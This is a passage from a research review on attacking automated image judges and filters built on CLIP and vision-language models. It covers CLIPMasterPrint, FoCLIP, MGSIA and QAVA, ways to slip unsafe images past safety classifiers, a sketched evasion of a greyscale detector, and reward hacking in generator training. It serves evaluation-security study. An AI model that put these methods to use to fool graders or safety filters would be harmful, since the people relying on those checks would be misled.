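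### Keeping part of the model private

Many systems put a small private classifier on top of public CLIP. The LAION detector, which LAION used to remove unsafe pictures from a large public training set, is a small classifier on CLIP embeddings. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, attacked it using only CLIP's weights. They changed unsafe pictures, by at most 8/255 per pixel, so that their embeddings moved towards those of 16 safe pictures. The detector's accuracy on unsafe pictures fell from 99.6 to 28.2 per cent. When the attack also used the classifier's weights, accuracy fell to zero. Hiding the classifier therefore helped, but CLIP's public weights were enough to cause most of the drop in accuracy.

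An attacker can also learn the private part of a model from its outputs. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) tests this on a three-class classifier built on public CLIP. The attacker fits a copy to the scores the classifier returns, then uses the copy to build images. After 128 queries, these images hit their target class every time. After 1,024, they scored within about 0.005 of images built with the real weights, and by 2,048 the paper treats the copy as equivalent to white-box access. This is a small, controlled test, but 2,048 queries is far fewer than the 558,000 used in the evolutionary search, presumably because the attacker already had most of the model.

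### Noise and altered photographs

The three kinds of CLIPMasterPrint look different. Gradient steps from a random image produce something close to coloured noise. The evolutionary search gives grainy, high-contrast patterns that are just as unrecognisable. PGD, which keeps every pixel within 15 levels of an existing picture, leaves the picture recognisable under a faint unnatural pattern.

PGD worked poorly for many captions at once when Freiberger and colleagues limited its changes to 10 levels or fewer. Even at 15 levels, the embeddings of the altered picture and its original had a cosine similarity of only 0.29, though a person would say the two pictures show the same thing. The high score also depended on the whole image, since blurring any one region of a CLIPMasterPrint for the artworks cut its image-text similarity by 0.1 to 0.2, while real artworks lost less. Cropping or blurring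 might therefore reveal such an image, unless the attacker prepares for these checks.

Raising the score for one caption takes a much smaller change to the image. Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, tested a perturbation budget of 2/255 on pictures from an editing benchmark, where the caption describes how the edited picture should look. Outputs from Imagic, a strong image editor, had an average score of 0.3031. The unedited source pictures averaged 0.2740, and PGD-style changes raised them to 0.3547. Such changes also raised the score of random noise from 0.2033 to 0.3037, just above the Imagic average. On an editing leaderboard that ranks by this score, a contestant could therefore beat a real editing system by returning the original picture with an invisible pattern added.

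### FoCLIP

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FoCLIP*, built on the CLIPMasterPrint attack and tried to get higher scores from clearer pictures. Like the gradient methods above, FoCLIP needs CLIP's weights. It minimises a loss with three terms:

loss = −(average similarity) + α × (variance of the similarities) + β × (pixel penalty)

The first term raises the average similarity to all the target captions. The variance term prevents most of the gain from going to only a few captions. Freiberger and colleagues had prevented this by maximising the lowest similarity. The pixel penalty grows when pixel values leave a chosen range. The coefficients α and β weight the second and third terms.

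Chen and colleagues report average gains of 42.7 per cent on the artwork captions and 27.3 per cent on ImageNet classes. Similarity for the artwork captions averaged nearly 0.66, with a high of 0.709 for the *Mona Lisa*. That average is more than double what the real artworks score, so the 42.7 per cent gain must be relative to some other baseline. It is consistent with a comparison to the earlier PGD images, which averaged about 0.46.

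The claim that FoCLIP preserves visual quality is weaker. The pixel penalty limits the range of values an image may use but, unlike a perturbation budget, doesn't keep the image close to the starting picture. Chen and colleagues tried different ranges and judged the results by eye. The clearest image scored only 0.32, about the same as a real artwork. They considered one that scored nearly 0.66 almost as clear, but didn't report asking anyone else to judge the images.

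### The greyscale test

Chen and colleagues also found that their images lose most of their score without colour. Converting them to greyscale cut the similarity by 63.2 per cent on average, compared with 8.5 per cent for ordinary pictures. They turned this into a test based on the average change

D(x) = average of | s(x, cᵢ) − s(grey x, cᵢ) |

over the target captions. The test flags an image if its similarity is high, D is above one threshold, and D divided by the similarity is above another. At the average rates, an attacked image that scores 0.66 would drop to about 0.24, and a real picture that scores 0.29 would drop to about 0.27.

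The test detected tampering with up to 91 per cent accuracy on a set with equal numbers of attacked and untouched pictures. (The paper also calls this figure precision, which would mean that 91 per cent of the flagged pictures had been attacked.) Chen and colleagues appear to have tuned the thresholds on the same pictures, which usually inflates accuracy. Attacks would also be much rarer in practice. If 1 picture in 100 were an attack and the test correctly classified 91 per cent of both attacked and untouched pictures, it would flag 91 attacked pictures and 891 untouched ones in every 10,000.

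An attacker who knows about the test could try to pass it. Chen and colleagues argue that this would be hard because the attacker has to keep the similarity high and D low, and the colour changes that raise the similarity most also raise D. They report no attempt to evade the test.

An attacker may be able to get around the greyscale check. Greyscale conversion takes a weighted average of red, green and blue, with weights that add up to 1, so a pattern that changes all three colours of a pixel by the same amount survives the conversion. The attacker can also optimise the similarity scores of the colour and greyscale versions together. An image that is grey from the start has D = 0 and always passes. Giving up colour would probably lower the best achievable score, but an attacker who can reach 0.66 can lose a lot of that and still score above the 0.3 of a real picture.

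### Repairs that new attacks weakened

Freiberger and colleagues attacked some of their repaired models, and the results support this doubt. In one repair, they trained CLIP to match noise and fooling images to a label that means "not a real picture". This lowered the old fooling image's score. But when they ran the evolutionary search against the retrained model, it produced a new image that scored about as well as real photographs.

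Their more successful repair narrows the modality gap. It moves every picture embedding a quarter of the way along the gap towards the captions, and every caption embedding a quarter of the way back. CLIP kept most of its accuracy, and the best fooling image went from outscoring 99.92 per cent of photographs to outscoring 3.2 per cent. An attacker who knew about the shift could still do much better than that:

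| Method | No repair | Old image, after the shift | New image, built for the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps from a random image | 99.92% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| PGD from an existing picture | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% |
| Evolutionary search | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% |

So the shift made the attack harder without stopping it, and anyone who looked only at the middle column would badly overestimate its effectiveness. The shift also increased the advantage of having access to gradients. The best gradient method beat the evolutionary search by 2 points without the shift and by almost 25 with it.

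Chowers and colleagues developed a version of the shift that moves only one of the two groups, in a direction chosen to leave CLIP's accuracy unchanged. This version made CLIP's answers more stable when they added random noise to the embeddings, rounded them, or rephrased the text. They didn't test it on images built to fool CLIP. Resistance to random noise is weak evidence of resistance to an attack, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with handwritten digits.

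Freiberger and colleagues also trained a separate network to spot PGD images by their visible patterns, and it was right 99.01 per cent of the time. Its test images came from the same attack as its training images, so the figure doesn't measure how well it works against an attacker who tries to avoid detection.

Rewording the caption might be another easy defence. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used PGD to lower the similarity between pictures and captions of the form "A photo of a dog". All the attacks succeeded on that wording. With richer descriptions of the same animals, only 64.8 per cent still lowered the score, and the figure fell to 28.6 per cent when the scorer also compared the descriptions with separate parts of the picture. Attacks that raise scores may not behave the same way. An attacker can also target many descriptions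 at once, as the paper does to produce stronger training examples for CLIP.

### Training CLIP to resist

Training on attacked images changes the model itself. Croce and colleagues used two existing methods of this kind. One, called FARE, starts with a copy of CLIP's image network. For each training picture x, it finds the small change δ that moves the copy's embedding furthest from the original network's embedding of the clean picture, and then trains the copy to undo the shift:

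loss = max over δ of ‖ original(x) − copy(x + δ) ‖²

The other method, TeCoA, trains the network to keep giving attacked pictures the right label. Both used changes of up to 4/255.

Croce and colleagues tested the retrained models as measures of image similarity, using a collection of human judgements about which of two pictures looks more like a third. Ordinary CLIP models agreed with people 82 to 87 per cent of the time on clean pictures and close to 0 per cent under attack with the same budget. The retrained models agreed 87 to 92 per cent of the time on clean pictures and 65 to 82 per cent under attack. Further training on the human judgements raised the best result under attack to 87 per cent.

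Training a network to resist attacks usually lowers its accuracy, so the improvement on clean pictures is surprising. Croce and colleagues suspect that the training makes the network rely less on fine patterns that people don't notice. Accuracy on ordinary image classification still fell, as usual. To check that the resistance wasn't just due to unhelpful gradients, they tried longer attacks, which made little difference, and a black-box attack, which did no better than the white-box ones.

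A filter for unsafe pictures also withstood attack better when it was built on a retrained model. Its accuracy on unsafe pictures fell from 98.4 to 82.8 per cent under attack, while the same filter built on ordinary CLIP fell from 99.4 to 4.2 per cent. These tests all compare pictures with other pictures, so they don't directly show how well a robust CLIPScore would work. They also limit the attacker to small changes. Someone making a CLIPMasterPrint from a random image can change it by any amount, and the resistance disappears when the changes are large enough.

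Ganz and Elad's model, CLIP-JEM, also handles that case. Its training combines attacked photographs with images the model generates. Each generated image starts as random noise and changes over 50 gradient steps to raise its similarity with a caption. The model then learns to give it a low score. These images are in effect new CLIPMasterPrints, made throughout training. The table shows the average similarities from the editing test. The attacks lower the scores of real edits and raise the other scores.

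| Pictures | CLIP | CLIP, attacked | CLIP-JEM | CLIP-JEM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real edits by Imagic | 0.3031 | 0.2053 | 0.2016 | 0.1951 |
| Unedited originals | 0.2740 | 0.3547 | 0.1811 | 0.1866 |
| Noise | 0.2033 | 0.3037 | 0.0905 | 0.0959 |

Under attack, CLIP ranks the real edits last, below even the noise, while CLIP-JEM still ranks all three correctly. However, the margin between real edits and unedited originals is less than 0.01 under attack, and the perturbation budget was only 2/255.

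The best evidence for CLIP-JEM is the pictures it can generate. Following its gradient for 50 steps from a random image produces a recognisable picture of what the caption describes, whereas following ordinary CLIP's gradient produces noise. Open weights are much less of a problem if the easiest way to raise a model's score is to draw the right thing. CLIP-JEM doesn't fully meet this condition, because it is still weak on where objects are in relation to each other, and an attacker could exploit that. The largest version also took ten days to train on eight GPUs.

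### What a higher similarity proves

Researchers often report the attacked model's own similarity score as evidence that an image now contains the target. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (Yang and Zhou, 2026) tests this inference and separates five claims that people tend to conflate: the attacker aimed at a target, the attacked model's similarity score rose, an unrelated model recognises the target, the change affects later systems such as captioning, and people see the target. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the paper's experiments cover the second and third.

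They attacked six image-text models, including ordinary CLIP and four versions trained to resist attack, and ran the resulting images through an independent image classifier. For each image, they measured how much the attack raised the classifier's score for the target class, then subtracted the average rise for 16 randomly chosen classes. For comparison, blending an image half and half with a real photograph of the target gave 5.37 on this measure.

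With a very large budget of 64/255, attacks on ordinary CLIP reached an average similarity of 0.49 but added only 0.79 on the independent measure, and the classifier ranked the target in its top five for 1.3 per cent of the images. Attacks on the TeCoA version reached a similarity of 0.32 but added 5.24, and the target made the top five for 29.3 per cent. So raising a robust model's score puts more of the target into the picture, in line with what Ganz and Elad saw when they generated pictures. No model's average reached the level of the half-and-half blend, but the three closest were within the uncertainty of that level, since a second measurement of it gave 4.65.

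Within each robust model, images whose similarity rose more also tended to show more of the target, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.51. Within ordinary CLIP, the correlation was about zero. Similarities also can't be compared across models. SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, had the lowest similarities and its images showed the least of the target, contrary to Yang and Zhou's prediction that models with higher similarities would show less of it.

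The finding applies to images optimised against CLIPScore, which can still be useful for other images. Optimising harder doesn't help. In a separate comparison on ordinary CLIP, 100 steps of PGD raised the similarity from 0.49 to 0.63, while the independent measure fell from 0.75 to 0.61.

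## Visual question-answering judges: higher scores from nearly invisible changes

Visual question-answering judges ask a model about a picture and turn its answers into a grade. They agree with people much better than CLIPScore does. *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2026) compared several metrics with human ratings of 800 generated pictures. The rank correlation with the ratings, where 1 means the same order, was 0.28 for CLIPScore. Among the question-answering judges, it was 0.46 for TIFA, 0.57 for DSG, and 0.71 for VQAScore with the model trained for it. VQAScore reached 0.75 when computed with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model not trained as a judge.

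Most of these judges run on open weights, so an attacker can compute their gradients just as easily as CLIP's.

### From a caption to a grade

The metrics differ in how many questions they use and how they score the answers. BLIP-VQA, from *T2I-CompBench++*, uses one question per object and multiplies the probabilities of "yes". The paper uses separate questions because the older method, in which BLIP captioned the picture and a program compared the caption with the prompt, often failed. For example, the caption might mention the chair and the curtains but omit their colours, which the prompt was testing.

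*TIFA* (2023) supplies about 4,000 prompts with 25,000 questions generated in advance, or roughly six per prompt. Some questions are yes-or-no and others are multiple choice. The score is the percentage that the answering model gets right, so a picture with five correct answers out of six scores 83.

DSG (Davidsonian scene graph) uses only yes-or-no questions about the objects, attributes and relations in the prompt. For "a blue chair beside a wooden table", the questions might be whether there is a chair, whether the chair is blue and whether it stands beside the table. VQAScore puts the whole caption into one question and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score.

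An attacker can raise VQAScore with any increase in the probability of "yes", but can raise DSG only by changing an answer from no to yes. Raising the probability from 0.60 to 0.70 adds 10 points to VQAScore and nothing to DSG, because the answer was already yes. Raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 adds only 2 points to VQAScore, but it changes the DSG answer to yes, which is worth 25 points on a prompt with four questions.

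Direct judge prompting asks the model to write a score. *T2I-CompBench++* includes prompts that ask for a score from 0 to 100 and describe what a picture must show to earn, for example, an 80 or a 60. VIEScore is another direct prompting method. The score depends only on the digits the model writes, so an attack has to make the model write different digits.

### Scores that move without an attacker

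Some of these scores are unstable even when nobody is trying to raise them. Zhang and Wan repeated their CLIPScore test, which adds 1 to the pixel values, on two question-based metrics. VQAScore changed by 0.44 on average and DSG by 3.09. The largest changes were 10.36 for VQAScore and 50 for DSG. DSG would change by 50 if one of two answers flipped. In one example, a picture of a green hot-rod sculpture had a VQAScore of 43.85, and a copy that looked identical had 33.49.

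They also regenerated all the pictures with three random seeds. VQAScore ranked the four image generators in the same order each time, while DSG swapped the second and third, which were less than one DSG point apart under every seed. On the same assumption as for CLIPScore, a contestant who submitted the better-scoring version of each picture would gain about 1.5 DSG points, enough to change the ranking, but only 0.22 VQAScore points.

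Zhang and Wan point out that a stable ranking can still be wrong. *CROC* (Leiter, Asano and colleagues, 2025) tested whether metrics score a matching picture and text above a mismatched pair. If the caption asks for a white sheep, for example, a picture of a white sheep should score higher than one of a blue sheep. VQAScore did best in most settings, but every open metric tested failed at least 24 per cent of the cases about body parts, and many had trouble with negation. A generator that colours the thumb when the prompt asked for the ring finger may therefore score no lower than one that colours the correct finger.

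### Raising the chance of "yes"

Wang and colleagues ran the main experiment on deliberate attacks in June 2026, using their test framework, RobustMLLMJudge. Two open 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, acted as judges. They graded 750 pictures that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 had made from GenAI-Bench prompts. Each picture was graded under six protocols: VQAScore, DSG, TIFA and three that ask for a written score.

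An attacker could try to raise each protocol's score separately, but a change tuned to one set of instructions may fail under another. Wang and colleagues reasoned that all six protocols depend on whether the judge believes that the things in the prompt are in the picture. Their attack, MGSIA, therefore starts by splitting the prompt into yes-or-no questions with DSG's method and adds a VQAScore-style question about the whole prompt. It then looks for a change δ to the image x that minimises

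loss = −average of log P("Yes" | x + δ, q) + λ × average of ‖h(x + δ, p) − μₚ‖²

The first average runs over the questions q, and it falls as the judge becomes more confident that each answer is "Yes".

The second average concerns the judge's internal state h, the list of numbers inside the network just before it starts to write its answer. Before the attack, the team had the judge score other, unaltered pictures using several stand-in grading prompts p, then averaged the internal states for the highest-scoring pictures to get μₚ. Minimising the distance between h and μₚ makes the altered picture's internal state resemble that of a high-scoring picture. The coefficient λ sets the weight of this term. The team ran 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255.

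Both terms require white-box access. The published VQAScore pseudocode from Lin and colleagues computes the logarithm of P("Yes") in PyTorch before converting it into a score, so it already provides the quantity an attacker would differentiate for the first term.

### Uneven gains

The table gives average scores before and after the attack. "T2I-Comp" is the written score from T2I-CompBench++, and "Fooling" is a grading prompt from an earlier study of judges' biases.

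| Protocol | LLaVA, before | LLaVA, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 63.0 | 98.6 | 75.4 | 89.0 |
| DSG | 87.4 | 98.1 | 82.4 | 96.6 |
| TIFA | 84.8 | 94.0 | 87.8 | 96.6 |
| VIEScore | 89.2 | 89.9 | 82.0 | 93.2 |
| T2I-Comp | 84.3 | 88.3 | 83.4 | 94.6 |
| Fooling | 84.8 | 88.3 | 81.0 | 94.0 |

After the attack, VQAScore on LLaVA could hardly separate good pictures from bad ones. Its average was 98.6, so at most 21 of the 750 pictures can have scored below 50. The attack used the questions from VQAScore and DSG, so the results on these two protocols show what happens when the attacker optimises for the same questions used in scoring. The other four protocols are a better test of whether the attack generalises.

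The changes raised Qwen's scores by about 9 to 14 points across all six protocols, but raised LLaVA's written marks by only 0.7 to 4.0 points. LLaVA's VIEScore had almost 11 points left to gain, so a likelier reason than a ceiling is that it hardly depends on the picture. Wang and colleagues tried nine other alterations, including blur, noise and black borders, and none moved it by more than 0.35 points. The same blur lowered Qwen's VIEScore by 7.2 points. A judge that gives almost every picture the same mark is hard to inflate but not very useful. Chen and colleagues also cite a finding by VIEScore's developers that LLaVA's marks correlated 90 per cent less well with human ratings than those of GPT-4V, a closed model.

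LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, but researchers still use it for grading. *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards* (2026) computes VQAScore with LLaVA-1.5, the combination whose score rose by 35.6 points.

The four generators in Zhang and Wan's test had VQAScores between about 76 and 91. A gain of 13.6 points, like the one on Qwen, would close most of the gap between the worst and the best, although the scales may not match exactly because their test used different pictures and prompts.

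The attack doesn't need its internal-state term to do this. Leaving the term out on LLaVA changed each of the five rechecked quality scores by less than 1 point. The choice of target word mattered much more. When the attack pushed LLaVA towards answering "100.0" instead of "Yes", VQAScore fell by 1.6 points and T2I-Comp rose by 2.7, compared with 3.6 for "Yes". Wang and colleagues think that a longer answer weakens the gradient by spreading it over several pieces of text. Increasing the budget beyond 12/255 helped little.

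They also used questions about harmless scenes to attack safety judges. Unsafe pictures then scored as safer under every protocol they tried, though by only 1 point in one case.

The experiment has no human ratings of the attacked pictures, so the claim that they didn't really improve is inferred from the small size of the allowed changes. This inference is reasonable, because a change of eight levels in 255 is unlikely to add a missing object such as a chair.

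### How much the weights contributed

An attacker without the weights can still edit the picture to try to raise a judge's score. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the most effective such edit was writing the prompt across the picture in translucent text. This raised LLaVA's VQAScore by 7.9 points, apparently because the model read the text and treated it as evidence. No other quality score on either model rose by more than about 1 point, and a viewer would probably notice the writing. MGSIA raised the same VQAScore by 35.6 points with a change that is hard to see.

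Having the weights did not guarantee success, though, because the attacker also needs a good objective to optimize. The team adapted two older methods, AttackVLM and Chain of Attack, which learn a small change that moves the picture towards the prompt, or towards a copy of the picture with the prompt written on it. Neither changed any quality score by more than 1.7 points. Another white-box attack, which makes the judge more likely to produce the text of the prompt, raised VQAScore by 16.8 points on LLaVA and 11.3 on Qwen.

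The comparison leaves out an attacker who has no gradients but can query the judge without limit. The edits made without the weights followed fixed recipes and did not use the judge's score. An evolutionary search like the one Freiberger and colleagues ran against CLIP would probably do better, especially against VQAScore, which changes slightly with every change in the picture. The gap between 7.9 and 35.6 points is therefore an upper estimate of what gradients add over unlimited queries.

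### Larger and specialised judges

Wang and colleagues tested whether a grader could avoid the attack by using a different model from the one the attacker has. They gave the pictures they had built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to a larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and to GPT-5, a closed model from OpenAI. They ran only the three written-mark protocols on GPT-5. The table shows the changes in score, with the effect of random noise on the 32B model for comparison.

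| Protocol | Attack, Qwen 7B | Attack, Qwen 32B | Attack, GPT-5 | Noise, Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | +13.64 | +11.40 | not tested | −0.12 |
| DSG | +14.26 | +5.58 | not tested | +0.24 |
| TIFA | +8.74 | +4.73 | not tested | +0.04 |
| VIEScore | +11.19 | +4.65 | +0.22 | +0.21 |
| T2I-Comp | +11.21 | +6.07 | +0.70 | +0.27 |
| Fooling | +12.98 | +3.62 | +0.02 | +0.78 |

On the larger Qwen model, the attack raised VQAScore from 79.2 to 90.6, keeping 84 per cent of the original gain. Under the other protocols, it kept between about 28 and 54 per cent. The result was similar for the LLaVA family, where the attack raised VQAScore on the 13-billion-parameter version from 67.4 to 80.8.

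Wang and colleagues see this as a way to manipulate large judges, which are often proprietary, with little computation. But both of the larger models in this test are open, so an attacker could download them and attack them directly, and the method only saves computation. The result would matter more if a company published a small model and graded with a large private one from the same family, but the experiment didn't test that case.

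The attack also worked on specialised evaluators. PerspectiveVision is a safety classifier trained from LLaVA, and LLaVA-Reward is a judge trained from Qwen2.5-VL. Images crafted using each evaluator's related general-purpose model raised PerspectiveVision's average safety score from 26.5 to 60.7 and LLaVA-Reward's from 34.8 to 61.7, while random noise added only 2.9 and 1.9 points. A developer who starts from a public model may therefore get limited protection from keeping the retrained weights private, as happened when Croce and colleagues tested hiding a small classifier on top of CLIP.

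Images altered using LLaVA also raised VQAScore from 81.8 to 88.6 when it was computed with CLIP-FlanT5, the model VQAScore's developers trained for it. CLIP-FlanT5 and LLaVA use different language models, but both process images with a CLIP image network, which probably helped the attack transfer.

### The GPT-5 result

When transferred to GPT-5, the attack kept 6 per cent of its gain on T2I-Comp, 2 per cent on VIEScore and about 0.1 per cent on Fooling. These results don't support Wang and colleagues' claims that the transfer to closed models is robust and that attackers can compromise commercial judges without knowing their weights.

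Gains this small could easily be chance. The 0.016-point rise on Fooling is a total of 12 points across 750 pictures, so one picture going from 80 to 92 would account for it. The other two gains are larger, but the paper reports no error bars and doesn't test how GPT-5 reacts to random noise. On the 32B Qwen model, noise alone raised the same three scores by an average of 0.42 points, compared with 0.31 for the attack on GPT-5.

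The gains are distinguishable from noise only if GPT-5's score changes vary little from picture to picture. With 750 pictures, the standard error of the average change is the standard deviation of the individual changes divided by √750 (about 27). By this rough calculation, the standard deviation would have to be below 9.5 points for the gain of 0.70 to be two standard errors above zero, and below 3 points for the gain of 0.22. Judges that score out of 100 often move in steps of 5 or 10, so a standard deviation below 9.5 is possible, but one below 3 is doubtful.

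Wang and colleagues also stress that all three scores rose, while their strongest rival attack lowered two of the three. If rises and falls were equally likely, all three would rise by chance one time in eight. The rival attack's 2.3-point drop on Fooling could be a real effect of that attack. If it was chance, then GPT-5's averages vary by chance by far more than any of MGSIA's gains.

This attack, built on one 7-billion-parameter model, barely changed GPT-5's scores, but that doesn't make GPT-5 a safe judge. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025) found that cruder, visible edits led GPT-4.1-mini, another closed judge, to favour the edited pictures. Other attackers have had more success with subtle changes.

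### Cleaning the picture first

A grader can also process each picture before scoring it, to try to destroy the pattern. Wang and colleagues tried four ways of doing this with VQAScore on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where untouched pictures score 75.4. They then rebuilt the attack to include the processing in its optimisation.

| Processing | Original attack | Attack built for the processing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 88.9 |
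| JPEG compression | 87.1 | 91.5 |
| Blur | 84.9 | 90.1 |
| Random crop | 79.9 | 87.8 |
| Denoising with a diffusion model | 79.3 | not reported |

Cropping and denoising removed about two-thirds or more of the original attack's score gain. Against the rebuilt attack, cropping removed very little, and compression and blur left scores higher than with no processing. Repairs to CLIP failed in much the same way when Freiberger and colleagues attacked the repaired models. Denoising did best against the original attack, but it is unknown how well it would work against an attacker who prepared for it.

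Another idea is to keep changing the prompts. Chen and colleagues use an open model to write new prompts for each evaluation and to score the resulting pictures with VQAScore. Twenty generated prompts came close to reproducing the official rankings of three benchmarks that use 28 to 105 times as many. New prompts make it harder for developers to train for the test, but they don't stop MGSIA, because a contestant who submits pictures sees the prompt first and can alter the picture afterwards.

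### Lowering someone else's score

A rival could use the same access to lower the scores of a competitor's pictures. The evidence for this comes from attacks that make question-answering models give wrong answers.

Early evidence suggested that asking many questions about a picture gives partial protection. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found that an attack aimed at the main object in a picture did much less harm to answers about other things. If the main object were a chair and someone attacked it to lower the picture's score, the answers about a nearby table would stay mostly intact, and TIFA or DSG would still give credit for them.

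Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *QAVA*, removed much of this protection. They attacked BLIP-2, a successor to the BLIP model in BLIP-VQA, and InstructBLIP, a related model that has answered the questions for both TIFA and VQAScore. In these models, a component called the Q-former condenses the picture into a short list of features and passes it to a language model. QAVA changes the picture so that these features move as far as possible from their original values:

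maximise average of ( Q(x, q) − Q(x + δ, q) )²

Here Q is the Q-former's output and q is a question. Zhang and colleagues drew the questions at random from a large public collection. The questions don't have to match the ones used in grading, or even be about the picture.

The attack was tested on 32 pictures with 50 questions each, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. It cut answer accuracy from 62.1 to 32.3 per cent for one version of BLIP-2 and from 78.0 to 44.9 per cent for one version of InstructBLIP. Attacking ten unrelated questions worked about as well as the usual attack on the 50 real ones and took about 5 per cent of the time. Attacking a single unrelated question worked nearly as well.

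The attack also worked across the two families. Pictures built on any of the seven other models lowered that BLIP-2 version's accuracy to between 22 and 29 per cent, further than pictures built with its own weights. The models use different language models but share a general design for processing images, so an attacker needs the weights of only one. LLaVA, which processes pictures differently, was less affected. Its accuracy fell from 78.3 per cent to between 64 and 69 per cent, even though the team added techniques to help the attack transfer.

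Wrong answers do not necessarily lower a picture's grade. On yes-or-no questions, which DSG relies on, InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 94 to 74 per cent. If the errors affect "yes" and "no" equally, a picture that fully matches its prompt would lose about 20 DSG points. But a picture that fails its prompt could gain points, since some correct "no" answers would turn into "yes", so this kind of sabotage hurts good pictures most.

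### BLIP-VQA

There seems to be no published attack that directly raises BLIP-VQA scores. Wang and colleagues took the written-mark prompts from T2I-CompBench++ but didn't test its BLIP metric. QAVA makes answers wrong but doesn't steer them towards "yes".

The formula offers no obvious protection. Because the score is a product, its logarithm is a sum:

log(score) = log P("yes" | x, q₁) + log P("yes" | x, q₂) + …

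Apart from a constant factor and the sign, this is the first term of MGSIA's loss. An attacker would only have to replace the judge with BLIP and use the metric's own questions. Because the probabilities are multiplied, gains on separate questions compound. Raising two answers from 0.5 to 0.9 each would lift the score from 0.25 to 0.81. A saboteur could ruin the score by pushing the probability of just one answer close to zero. It is unclear how far BLIP's probabilities would move, since LLaVA and Qwen responded so differently to the same attack.

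A developer can also raise the score by training on it. *T2I-CompBench++* describes a method called GORS, which generates several pictures per prompt, keeps those that score above a threshold and fine-tunes the generator on them, giving the highest-scoring pictures the most weight. Because using the same metric to choose the training pictures and to grade the result could bias the comparison, the paper adds a version in which other models choose the pictures. For colours, shapes and textures, this version uses BLIP-VQA only for grading and chooses pictures with Grounded-SAM, which marks the regions of a picture that match a piece of text. The method then checks, for example, whether the region for "blue" overlaps the region for "chair".

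Other developers don't have to keep the two roles apart. Kasaei and colleagues list BLIP-VQA, TIFA, DSG and VQAScore among the reward models for improving image generators, and anyone can download the models behind them for either purpose.

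## Image preference models: one public model for training and grading

Scores can also rise without anyone attacking the scoring model. A developer who trains an image generator to score well on a public model, and then reports that model's score, will see a gain whether or not the pictures improved. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 are downloadable reward models commonly used for both training and grading. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that ImageReward starts from BLIP, while PickScore and HPSv2 start from CLIP. The paper also reports that PickScore learned from users' choices among more than 500,000 generated pictures, and HPSv2 from 798,000 human preferences.

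A reward model can pass on problems in its training data to a generator tuned with it. PickScore's data came from a web application where people typed any prompt they liked and picked the better of two pictures. A notable number of the prompts were sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) warns that tuning a generator with PickScore may therefore make it produce unsuitable pictures from innocent prompts.

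Researchers also use the same models to grade generators. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3 (a 2025 successor to HPSv2) because models trained on human judgements should track preferences better than CLIPScore does. This is a good reason as long as nobody has tuned the generator against those models or closely related ones.

### Four routes to a higher reward

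The simplest route is best-of-n sampling, which needs only scores and leaves the generator unchanged.

The second route is the one Kasaei and colleagues take in CARINOX, a successor to a 2024 method called ReNO. It adjusts the random noise from which a diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts each picture. Each step moves the noise along the gradient of the reward:

new noise = noise + η × (∂R/∂image) × (∂image/∂noise)

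Here R is the total reward and η is the step size. CARINOX takes 50 such steps from each of five starting points and keeps the best result. It uses generators that produce a picture in one step, because gradients tend to vanish or explode when they pass through many generation steps. With one of these generators, SD-Turbo, CARINOX takes about a minute per picture on a high-end graphics card, compared with 0.15 seconds for SD-Turbo alone.

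The third route computes the same kind of gradient but uses it to change the generator's weights, so the effect carries over to every later prompt. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) traces this route to ReFL, a method introduced with ImageReward, and to DRaFT, which used HPSv2 and PickScore.

Reinforcement learning, the fourth route, also changes the generator's weights but requires only the reward model's scores. The generator makes a group of pictures for each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the generator on pairs of better and worse pictures, which a reward model can select by score.

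| Route | What changes | What the scorer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Best of several samples | The choice of picture | Scores |
| Noise optimisation | The starting noise | Gradients |
| Back-propagation into the generator | The generator's weights | Gradients |
| Reinforcement learning or DPO | The generator's weights | Scores |

Kasaei and colleagues' results roughly show how much gradients add. With SD-Turbo, choosing among samples raised the average score on T2I-CompBench++ from 0.39 to 0.47, while noise optimisation raised it to 0.55. The optimiser also took many more steps per picture, so the gradients don't account for the whole difference.

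Reinforcement learning doesn't need an enormous number of scores. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that generates 1,152 pictures per round for 150 rounds, or 172,800 in all. A scorer as fast as CLIPScore could grade them in about 43 minutes. A company that kept its reward model private but sold access to the scores could easily supply that many scores.

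### HPSv2 training that other scorers approved

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, used reinforcement learning to tune FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on 5,000 prompts with HPSv2 as the only reward. They then measured image quality with PickScore, ImageReward and Aesthetic Score, a public predictor of visual appeal. They checked whether the pictures matched their prompts with T2I-CompBench and their own UniGenBench, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checks specific details of pictures made from 600 prompts.

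| Grader | Before | After HPSv2 training |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.13 | 6.20 |
| UniGenBench, overall | 61.30 | 58.77 |
| UniGenBench, style | 83.90 | 75.20 |
| T2I-CompBench, overall | 48.17 | 46.77 |
| T2I-CompBench, counting | 61.88 | 56.34 |
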